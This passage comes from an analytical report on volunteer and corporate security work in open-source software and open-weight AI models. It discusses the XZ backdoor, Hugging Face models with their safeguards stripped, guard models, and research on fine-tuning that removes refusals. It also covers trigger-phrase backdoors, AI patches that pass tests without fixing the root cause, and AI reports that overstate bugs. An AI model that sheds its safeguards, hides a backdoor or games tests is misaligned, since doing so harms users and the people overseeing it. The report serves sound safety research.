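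A low average would matter less if every important project had a specialist who did most of the security work. The 2.27% figure can't show whether that is so, because a community with a few dedicated experts could have the same average as one in which everyone spends a few minutes on security and nobody knows much about it.

More than half of these contributors earned money specifically for developing open-source software, and employers paid 48.7% of respondents for their contributions. Lack of pay therefore can't fully explain why respondents spent so little time on security. Even if unpaid respondents had spent none, paid respondents would have averaged only about 4.4% of their time, counting each person equally.

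Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project and publish new versions. Tidelift, a company that sells businesses support from maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them in 2024. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* reports that 60% were unpaid. Security took up 11% of their time, compared with 4% in Tidelift's 2021 survey. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to have adopted important security and maintenance practices. For example, *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior* reports that 53% of paid maintainers had several people review each change, compared with 27% of unpaid ones. Half of the paid maintainers and a third of the unpaid ones had a set process for managing the outside code their projects relied on.

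Tidelift's business depends on the idea that paying maintainers makes software safer, so it had a reason to look for and publicise this result. Popularity may explain part of the gap, because companies tend to pay for widely used projects, which can find a second reviewer more easily. The increase from 4% to 11% is still notable, since the three years between the surveys included one of the worst security failures in open-source history. These figures aren't comparable with the 2.27% from 2020, because maintainers, unlike most contributors, are responsible for handling security reports.

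Later surveys give less information about volunteers. The Open Source Initiative's *The 2026 State of Open Source Report* (2026) covers organisations that use open-source software. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open source has won. Now comes the hard part*, these organisations spend nearly half of their development time on maintenance and production problems, and most often struggle with security updates and patching. They spend that time on their own systems and may send little of the work back to the projects. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, reports in *maintainer burnout is real* that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and 36% had considered it. The share who complained that the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile had risen from 32% to 38% since the previous survey.

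### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ

OpenSSL is a code library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In 2011 a doctoral student contributed a feature that let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, which the new code did not verify. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's reviewer missed the mistake. *Are All Bugs Shallow?* notes that the flaw, later named Heartbleed, went undetected for about two years despite the library's huge user base.

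Hardly anyone had been checking OpenSSL's code. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on it. A Google employee and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the flaw independently in 2014. Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, on why damaging flaws were turning up in open code if Linus's law was true: "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking."

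In response to Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and 13 technology companies pledged $3.9 million over three years. Some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Google also began to maintain its own version of OpenSSL, and the OpenBSD developers started another.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. Volunteers maintained Log4j through the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, mostly in the evenings after their other jobs. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let a logged message trigger a request to another computer. An attacker who got a program to log a certain line of text, for instance by typing it into a chat window, could make that program download and run the attacker's code. Security researchers described this type of attack at a large conference in 2016, but no one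 reported the flaw to Log4j's maintainers until Chen Zhaojun of the Chinese company Alibaba did in November 2021.

After the flaw became public that December, many people examined the code. They soon showed that the first fix was incomplete, and the maintainers released several more versions within weeks. This was Linus's law working as Raymond described it, but eight years after the flaw was introduced. In February 2022, Microsoft and Google put $5 million into Alpha-Omega, a new programme to improve the security of important open-source projects. That May, a group of companies pledged a further $30 million to a wider plan.

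The danger to XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, came from an outside contributor. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements, while other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that Collin was too slow and should share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on many Linux servers.

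Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed while testing a database that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ and published his findings in March 2024, before most Linux users had received the affected versions. Reading the code would have been a poor way to find the backdoor, because its author had hidden the main part in binary test files, which people don't read. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository.

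Specific spending is harder to tie to XZ than to the other two cases. In November 2024, GitHub and several partners announced a $1.25 million fund for maintainers who took part in security training, but they intended it for open-source projects in general.

Employees of large technology or security companies found all three flaws, although Freund was not looking for one. Three disasters are not a fair sample of outside scrutiny, since a volunteer who quietly corrects a mistake before release doesn't make the news. But they weaken the idea that a large number of unpaid people are checking the code. Openness helped because it let employees of other companies investigate, though in XZ it also helped the attacker get in.

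### Whether company money replaced volunteer work

At OpenSSL, new funding mostly added to volunteer work rather than replacing it, because there was so little volunteer work to replace. The surveys don't establish whether this holds for open-source software as a whole. Maintainers surveyed by Tidelift reported spending a larger share of their time on security in 2024 than in 2021, while companies also put in more money, so volunteers did not obviously cut back. But neither survey followed the same people before and after their projects received funding, so the results would not identify a volunteer who stopped checking code because a company had hired someone to do it.

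The curl project's software transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. Engineers at Aisle, which makes AI security tools, spent about a year examining curl's code. Their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, as curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). Aisle's staff also wrote several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg credited the partnership with letting curl find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever before. In this case the company's work complemented the maintainers' own and gave them more to do.

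Companies' behavior before Heartbleed is the clearer sign of crowding out. They could easily have paid for a second full-time OpenSSL developer, but they did so only after the flaw became public. Until then, each could assume that someone else was checking the library, and they relied more on a reputation for scrutiny than on any scrutiny they had confirmed. Their situation resembles that of the developer who expects six units of outside work and receives two.

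A project that relies mainly on company money faces a different risk. The Linux Foundation and its Harvard colleagues asked what would happen if a company that paid contributors lost interest, and they advised projects to balance corporate interests with the projects' own.

### AI and the backlog of software flaws

For most of this history, flaws were hard to find but fairly quick to repair. With AI, finding them has become easier than repairing them. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its most capable models to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source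 projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

Seven months later, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026: *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

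The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. Anthropic (2026) knew of 629 patched flaws on 2 November, out of 5,087 that it had reported to 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells the models that found the flaws.

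Even by Anthropic's figures, only 12% of the reported flaws had a patch by November. That was up from 6% in May (97 of 1,596), according to a copy of the dashboard's text that Openwall (2026) published. But the number without a patch roughly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were only days old, and some were probably mistaken, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first.

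Much of the delay comes before anyone starts writing a fix. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws. The security firms Anthropic hired had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures whether the model found a real bug more than whether the report was useful.

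In November Anthropic sent curl 45 vulnerability reports through OSS Scanner, a free service that gives maintainers results that no human has reviewed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the team had confirmed only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw it described. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities, and noted that most described problems no user had ever encountered.

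Curl's maintainers had asked for these reports, but they were already receiving many others. In September 2025, the project got three or four security reports a week, which a team of seven assessed, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026, after a flood of AI-written ones about flaws that did not exist. The reports soon returned even without rewards, and in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg reported about ten a day. By October he considered them "typically accurate and correct" (*ignore the slop*, 2026). The accurate reports were more useful but took more work, because the team could no longer dismiss most of them at a glance.

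Assessing a report takes hours or days, but fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick, according to slides from Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Some of Anthropic's 45 reports came with a patch that was almost right, but more often a person had to study the report and write one. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

AI might eventually take over more of the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. The researchers, who work for the security company 1Password, chose difficult cases, so results may be better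 for simpler flaws. Newer models may also do better. Maintainers still have to check unreliable patches. Curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, partly because many people were submitting AI-assisted changes that they did not seem to understand.

In October curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the key maintainers were overloaded and that the change was part of a "survival strategy". He accepted that it would give attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. He expected each report to take as much work as before but hoped more people would share it.

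Nothing in curl's experience suggests that outside help led its maintainers to do less. Several of them sell curl support to customers who expect secure releases, and the project's reputation depends on those releases, so they had reasons to keep working on security. Lack of time limited what they could do. An extra report improves the software only if somebody can deal with it, and trivial reports take attention from more serious problems. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with their most serious reports. The service is therefore hardest to use for the projects with the fewest people, which probably need the most help.

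### How far the record applies to weights

Of these cases, the XZ backdoor is the closest to a fault in a model's weights, because its author hid the main part where nobody would read it. Freund found it by noticing slow logins, a lucky side effect of the backdoor. Outsiders can also test how a model behaves, but a model trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase might run at its normal speed and answer every other question properly. A tester would have to guess the phrase.

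The Chromium results probably apply to models too. A model may have millions of users, but few of them know enough about making pathogens to recognise a dangerous answer. Most software contributors preferred building features to checking security, and there is no obvious reason why people who adapt models would be different.

Reports about models are likely to be harder to assess than reports about software. Curl's maintainers can run the example that comes with a report and see whether the program crashes, yet they still rejected Anthropic's classification of 40 out of 45 reports. A language model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Whether the answer is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they already know, so two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree.

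Open-weight models differ most from open-source software in how they are repaired, because outsiders cannot send a developer such as Mistral a corrected line of its model. They can supply examples for further training or publish a fine-tuned copy, but only the developer can change the official version, and it must then check that the new training has not damaged something else. Even after that, copies people have already downloaded stay uncorrected. If finding flaws becomes as easy in models as it has in software, the backlog of unrepaired flaws could grow faster than it does in software, because each repair needs more of the developer's own work.

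Open-weight developers often have much more money than most open-source projects. Meta, unlike Collin, can hire as many people as it needs to read reports and retrain models. But the companies that relied on OpenSSL could also have afforded to check it, and they didn't until it failed. A business that builds a product on an open-weight model may assume that the developer has tested the model thoroughly. The developer may assume that the business will do the testing if it shares Mensch's view that application makers are responsible for safe distribution.

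## Counts of what contributors build from open-weight models

Outside contributors share many of their modified models publicly, mostly on Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million models by September 2025. Each model has a repository, a page with its files and usually a description and a download count. Anyone can search these pages, so researchers can count what people have built. They have mostly counted safety-stripped models and know much less about how many models outsiders have made safer.

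### How many safety-stripped models there are

The fullest count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026, with search terms in English, Chinese and Japanese. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and discard 30% of them as irrelevant. That left 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of stripped models with others, and 178 datasets.

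A compressed copy stores a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The person who makes one starts from a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but about 1,800 of the copies were made from one producer's 192 originals. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying was far more concentrated, with three of at least 1,011 accounts making 52% of the copies. Two of the three worked mainly with stripped models. The third had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, without focusing on stripped ones.

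Producers published about 89 originals a month until an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period after the tool appeared, people were still making about 155 a month by other means, so the tool may not explain the whole rise. But a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how their producers made them, and some of those may also have come from the tool. One account used the tool to strip models from 72 families in 79 days. The jump in output shows that stripping a model had become easier, but it doesn't mean that four times as many people wanted stripped models.

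10a Labs acknowledges that it had GPT-5 classify each repository once, had no human check a sample, and did not measure the error rate, so the total could be too high or too low. The search also left out Chinese hosting sites, private repositories and direct downloads, which makes the total too low.

Two earlier studies tested whether models presented as lacking safeguards would answer harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of such models from 1,303 accounts and tested 20 of the models with 50 prompts, nearly all of them plain requests for something harmful. The 20 models complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. The selection favoured large and recent models, so the average for all 8,608 may differ. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced which models and datasets other models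 were built from and identified 11,598 models without safeguards. A sample of 84 answered 69% of harmful questions, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. These results suggest that most models presented as lacking safeguards do lack them, though many still refuse some requests.

Journalists have reported smaller totals. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a republished story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made with one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models under three common labels in July.

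| Source | Date of count | Repositories | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models found through words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, compressed copies, blends and datasets |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models made with one removal method |
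| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models carrying one of three labels |

The totals go up and down because each source counted something different, so they don't show a trend. Only figures from a single source, such as 10a Labs' monthly output, show growth.

The definition matters most in Lin and colleagues' study. Their most downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, which Mistral itself released without a moderation mechanism. Seven of their ten most downloaded models, accounting for about 40% of all downloads in the study, are unmodified releases from Mistral or from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that published early open models. These seven are evidence of what the original developers chose to leave out, not of outsiders undoing a developer's work.

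### How much people use them

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for all stripped models combined, with figures missing for about a tenth of the models. One ordinary, modest-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million. These figures suggest that, at least on Hugging Face, the share of use that moves to stripped copies is well below the 30% in the economic example, where the developer has noticeably less reason to build safeguards.

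Downloads are a rough guide to use, however. A company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times, because each new machine needs a copy, while a hobbyist may download a stripped model once and run it for a year. Download counts may therefore overstate the use of ordinary models relative to stripped ones. But evidence from hosted services also suggests that stripped models are used less. Sokhansanj checked a large service that rents programmers access to models, and only one of the 529 on offer was stripped. Some companies do specialise in stripped models. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that paid a well-known producer to make a stripped version of a Mistral model, which community accounts then copied 73 times.

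*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that over 70% of models on Hugging Face had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of the total. Downloads of stripped models are also concentrated. The five most popular accounts received 60.6% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. In a June 2026 list on Hugging Face, one stripped model had 437,000 downloads and another had about 5,000.

Compressed copies make up a larger share of repositories than of downloads. Sokhansanj found signs of compression in 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure is probably too low, because many descriptions don't mention compression. The account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest source of compressed copies alone had 21.5% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data.

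Programmers also build stripped models into applications. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 projects that used or recommended one. Chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools 16% each. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The growth began months before the automated removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to a registry that lets people install a model with one command. A single family of stripped models, available there by default, powered 30% of the applications. Programmers therefore seem to choose among a few convenient models, so another thousand originals may make little difference to them.

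10a Labs classed 25% of the applications as malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It reported none as harmless, not even the document processors. Lin and colleagues, who had two security professionals read the projects, judged only 14 of 229 GitHub applications (6%) malicious and most of the others benign. All 14 were for adult role-play or stories, a category in which they put a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The percentages differ partly because the studies defined "malicious" differently. 10a Labs counted hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which is broad enough to cover a lot of lawful fiction.

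### Why people want them

Producers' descriptions of their models give some idea of demand. In Lin and colleagues' data, producers advertised 44% of the models for uncensored content in general and about 30% for adult role-play, often with erotic or dark themes. They advertised under 4% for offensive cybersecurity and about 3% for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models sometimes refuse reasonable questions. The descriptions don't show how people use the models, though, and a model advertised for stories can also be used to write phishing emails.

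Many of these uses are lawful. The head of Alice, an AI security company, told NPR that models without safeguards help with security research and with catching criminals. A terrorism researcher added that police might use one to simulate an attack. Users also complain that ordinary models refuse harmless requests. If many people download copies without safeguards for that reason, developers could reduce demand for them by training their models to refuse more accurately.

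Other uses are plainly harmful. The same story describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a New York skyscraper, and a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues describe a paid role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, some of whom shared prompts that implied child sexual abuse. They also found 32 posts on three criminal forums that promoted stripped models or explained how to use them. Nobody knows how common such cases are, because people run the models on their own computers, where the developers can't see what they ask.

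### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear how the policy applies to a model that answers every request, since its maker may have had no particular purpose in mind. Lin and colleagues report that, in July 2025, 16.5% of the models they identified were labelled as not suitable for every audience. Hugging Face generally acted only after users complained.

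In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other stripped models on the site, and that other creators were advertising theirs for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed that model and not the others. Stokel-Walker argues that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face makes the site's choices more important. The purchase also means that one company both publishes safety tools for open models and owns the main site that distributes stripped ones.

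Taking down an original model does little once other accounts have copied it. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had also spread to at least one of five other platforms. 10a Labs suggests that the copying accounts are the main bottleneck in the supply, since three of them make half of the copies. But removing them may achieve less than this implies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, which had made 936 copies, yet 10a Labs reports that those models persist elsewhere. Copying is largely automatic, so a new account could replace an old one fairly quickly, though removal would still inconvenience casual users.

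### Who builds guard models

The other side of the comparison consists of tools that make open models safer. The best documented are guard models. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. It fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on about 14,000 examples to label text as safe or unsafe under six categories of harm, and *Opir* (2026), which describes a newer safety classifier, credits it with pioneering the approach. Many others have followed, and several of them build directly on someone else's model:

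| Guard model | Builder | Built on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | Meta's Llama |
| Aegis | NVIDIA | Meta's Llama Guard |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Google's Gemma |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | Alibaba's Qwen |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | Mistral 7B |
| BeaverDam | PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University | Meta's Llama |
| PolyGuard | University researchers | Alibaba's Qwen |

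The details come from *TRACE* (2026), *ExpGuard* (2026) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), which compare guard models. Large technology companies built and funded the best-known ones. OpenAI joined them in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, developed with help from ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools for online platforms. ROOST's funders include OpenAI, Google and other technology companies, so the non-profit part of this work also depends partly on the industry.

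A company's guard model counts as outside work when it protects another developer's model. Llama Guard is part of Meta's own safety investment when it screens a Llama model, but if a bank uses it to screen a Mistral model, Meta becomes an outside contributor to Mistral's safety. NVIDIA's Aegis is outside work on Meta's guard model, and WildGuard is close to the community guardrails that Mistral hoped for in 2023. These are all real contributions, but hardly any came from the unpaid volunteers that the phrase "open-source community" suggests.

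Smaller groups have concentrated on gaps in language coverage. PolyGuard's makers trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and *Bielik Guard* (2026) presents safety classifiers made specifically for Polish. Companies can match this coverage, at least nominally, since Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages. Polish speakers may still be better at recognising Polish insults, in which case their work would add something that Alibaba's does not.

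Datasets and test suites circulate in the same way. According to *TRACE*, Meta and Google trained their early guard models partly on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human judgements about AI answers. Anthropic does not release its models' weights. The Allen Institute trained WildGuard on about 87,000 examples, and NVIDIA used more than 500,000 for a later guard model. HarmBench, a public set of tests for harmful behaviour, includes classifiers built on Llama and Mistral models. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together people who work on such tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the record of that meeting, surveys the available content filters and identifies tools that were still missing.

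Download counts are an even worse measure of use for guard models than for stripped ones. A company might download Llama Guard once and use it to screen millions of conversations, or download it every day for a test that never reaches a customer. Guard models also help only where somebody chooses to run them, and each one takes extra computing power and delays every answer.

The order in which these tools appeared is some evidence that outside work does not fully replace a developer's own. NVIDIA, Google and the Allen Institute all published guard models in 2024, yet Meta released new versions of Llama Guard that year and again in 2025. Mistral had the most to gain from leaving the job to others, but it eventually built its own guard model, Shieldstral, even though WildGuard had been available for some time. The outside models may still have had a smaller effect. Without them, Meta might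 have put more people on Llama Guard, and Mistral might have built Shieldstral sooner.

### How people who build on open models handle safety

Arthur Mensch's proposed division of labour would make the businesses that build applications responsible for guardrails. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao and colleagues asked such developers about the failures that worried them, the precautions they took and the difficulties they met at each stage of a project, from choosing a model to running the finished product. Developers were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. They lacked concrete guidelines, and poor documentation made it hard to know what they were getting.

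Customers could reward a developer for its safety work when they choose a model. If they seldom check that work, a developer that tests thoroughly gains little over one that doesn't. The study covers AI failures broadly, including biased answers and leaked data, so it is weaker evidence of whether these businesses would notice a model that helps with weapons.

Better documentation would help, but *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), based on interviews with developers who share generative models, found that they were unsure what to include, how to report it, and who was responsible for doing so. Earlier research cited in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) found that only 14% of 159,132 models on Hugging Face clearly identified their training datasets with tags. Large companies leave gaps too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*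 (2026) reviewed which safety techniques the developers of widely downloaded models had reported using, and recorded "no mention" in five categories for LG's EXAONE-Deep.

Discussion pages show what users raise once they have a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, collected 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and used a trained classifier to identify 8,421 of them, or about 4%, as being about security. The number rose almost tenfold between 2022 and 2024, partly because Hugging Face had only introduced discussions in late 2022. Original models attracted an average of 2.55 security reports, against 1.69 for models adapted from them. Outside scrutiny therefore falls more heavily on the models that others depend on, as supporters of openness would hope.

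Most of the security discussion concerns ordinary software, however. The researchers read 753 of the security posts from Hugging Face and GitHub and recorded every problem and solution they found. The most common problems were incompatible files, unsafe code and outdated components. Problems with model outputs appeared in about 11% of posts, and problems with prompts in about 8%. For these two kinds together, the researchers recorded 164 problems but only 33 solutions, such as content filters or safer prompts. For data, they recorded 77 problems and six solutions, and for outside software components, 201 problems and 192 solutions. The solutions don't match the problems one for one, but the difference is large. Users can update a faulty component themselves, whereas fixing a fault in the weights usually requires more training.

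Few people seem to work on such repairs together. Vake and colleagues studied models that 1,829 authors had entered in a public ranking on Hugging Face. About 200 of those authors had made half of the models, and most repositories had only one account maintaining them. Contributors improved average scores over time and made models smaller with little loss of accuracy. But the ranking's six tests covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, not whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The ranking therefore gives contributors no reason to improve safeguards, and some reason to weaken them if refusals lower scores.

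### Setting the two counts side by side

There are thousands of stripped originals and, at most, a few hundred known guard models and safety datasets. Outsiders could be doing far more to weaken open models than to protect them, but the repositories aren't enough to establish this.

The searches were more likely to find models with safeguards removed than models made safer. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs looked for words that advertise missing safeguards, which producers of stripped models use because their audience searches for them. A business that fine-tunes a model to refuse more reliably has no such audience and may never publish the result. Lin and colleagues did label 1,218 models whose descriptions said their makers had trained them for safety, but they took these only from companies, non-profits and similar organisations, so the list excluded safer versions made by individuals.

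Repositories also differ greatly in how much work they take. A person can strip a model's safeguards in a few minutes with the automated tool, and an account that makes compressed copies can process thousands of models, whereas Alibaba used 2.8 million training examples for YuFeng-XGuard. Each result counts as one repository, or as several if the maker uploads different sizes. This inflates the count of protective models too. Meta's five Llama Guard models from 2023 to 2025 are successive versions and sizes of one company product, so counting them doesn't show how many outsiders took part.

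It makes no sense to subtract the count of models with their safeguards removed from the count of guard models, because the two mostly affect different people. Guard models protect users of applications from accidents and casual abuse. If a hospital runs an open model behind Llama Guard, its patients are just as safe after a stranger downloads a copy of the same model without safeguards. But guard models offer almost no protection against someone who runs a model at home in order to do harm.

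Companies that host open models could supply better figures, because they can see how many conversations pass through a guard model and how many go to stripped copies. They can't see use on private computers, but researchers could at least survey people about why they chose a stripped model and whether an ordinary one had refused them first.

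## Experiments on safeguards that must survive modification

People have already published thousands of models with their safety training removed. The easier safety training is to remove, the less it protects against anyone who wants it gone, whether the developer or an outsider trained the model to be safe.

The training still protects ordinary users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, though they can download a copy of the model with the safeguards already removed.

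### How much danger the safeguards hold back

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit FAR.AI compared models with and without their safeguards. They tested five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They measured compliance as the share of openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that a model answered. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions cover related but harmless facts, so models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two gives a rough score for how much dangerous help a model would provide. For example, a model that gets 80% of the knowledge questions right but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 95% once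 its safeguards are removed, it scores 0.76. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.72.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. Most of the originals scored below 0.05 whatever their size because they rarely complied, but larger stripped versions scored higher. The gap widened with size in both families.

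A developer that tests only the version it plans to release could easily miss this. Its results would look about as reassuring for a 405-billion-parameter model as for a 1-billion-parameter one, although the larger model contains far more knowledge. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said it had evaluated chemical, biological and nuclear risks but published neither the methods nor the results.

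The score is a proxy, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model may know less about dangerous questions than about the harmless ones in the test. Guessing can also inflate the score. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The smallest Llama's 55% therefore shows little real knowledge, and the true gap probably widens faster with model size than the measured gap does.

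One of the two methods for removing safeguards made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the damage was smaller in larger models. The other barely changed the quality of those answers, so a loss of quality may not deter people from removing safeguards.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 21 models and nine ways of modifying them. An automated judge scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly it complied. The researchers excluded any modification that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. The judge still scored every model above 0.74 after its most harmful modification, including five with extra defences. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early trials on two larger ones, with 32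 billion and 70 billion, gave similar results.

### Weakening by accident

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data was harmless and the user did not intend to weaken them. For example, a company might train a model on its customer-service records and end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. If the company then offers that model to the public, other people can misuse it.

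Later tests by Hossain and colleagues confirmed that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to help with harmful requests while barely reducing their abilities. It did much less damage than a deliberate attack. One Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. An extra defence lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but did not change the score after malicious fine-tuning, so a safeguard that fails against attackers may still reduce accidental damage.

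These accidents complicate Arthur Mensch's view that application makers should be responsible for safety. Once an application maker fine-tunes a model, the developer's test results no longer apply, so someone needs to test the model again. The application maker is best placed to do this but may not know that its training has changed the model's refusals. In this case, outside work on a model creates a need for more safety work.

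### Training a model to resist tampering

One response is to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails to remove its safeguards. Typically, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights until those attacks stop working. Researchers often measure a defence by how many fine-tuning steps, or small updates to the weights, it withstands. The more steps it withstands, the more time and computing power an attacker needs.

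Inventors of these methods have often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but other researchers who tested the methods got much lower figures. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a model resist relearning dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who develops such defences, said in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that they usually last a few dozen steps, or "maybe a couple hundred at best".

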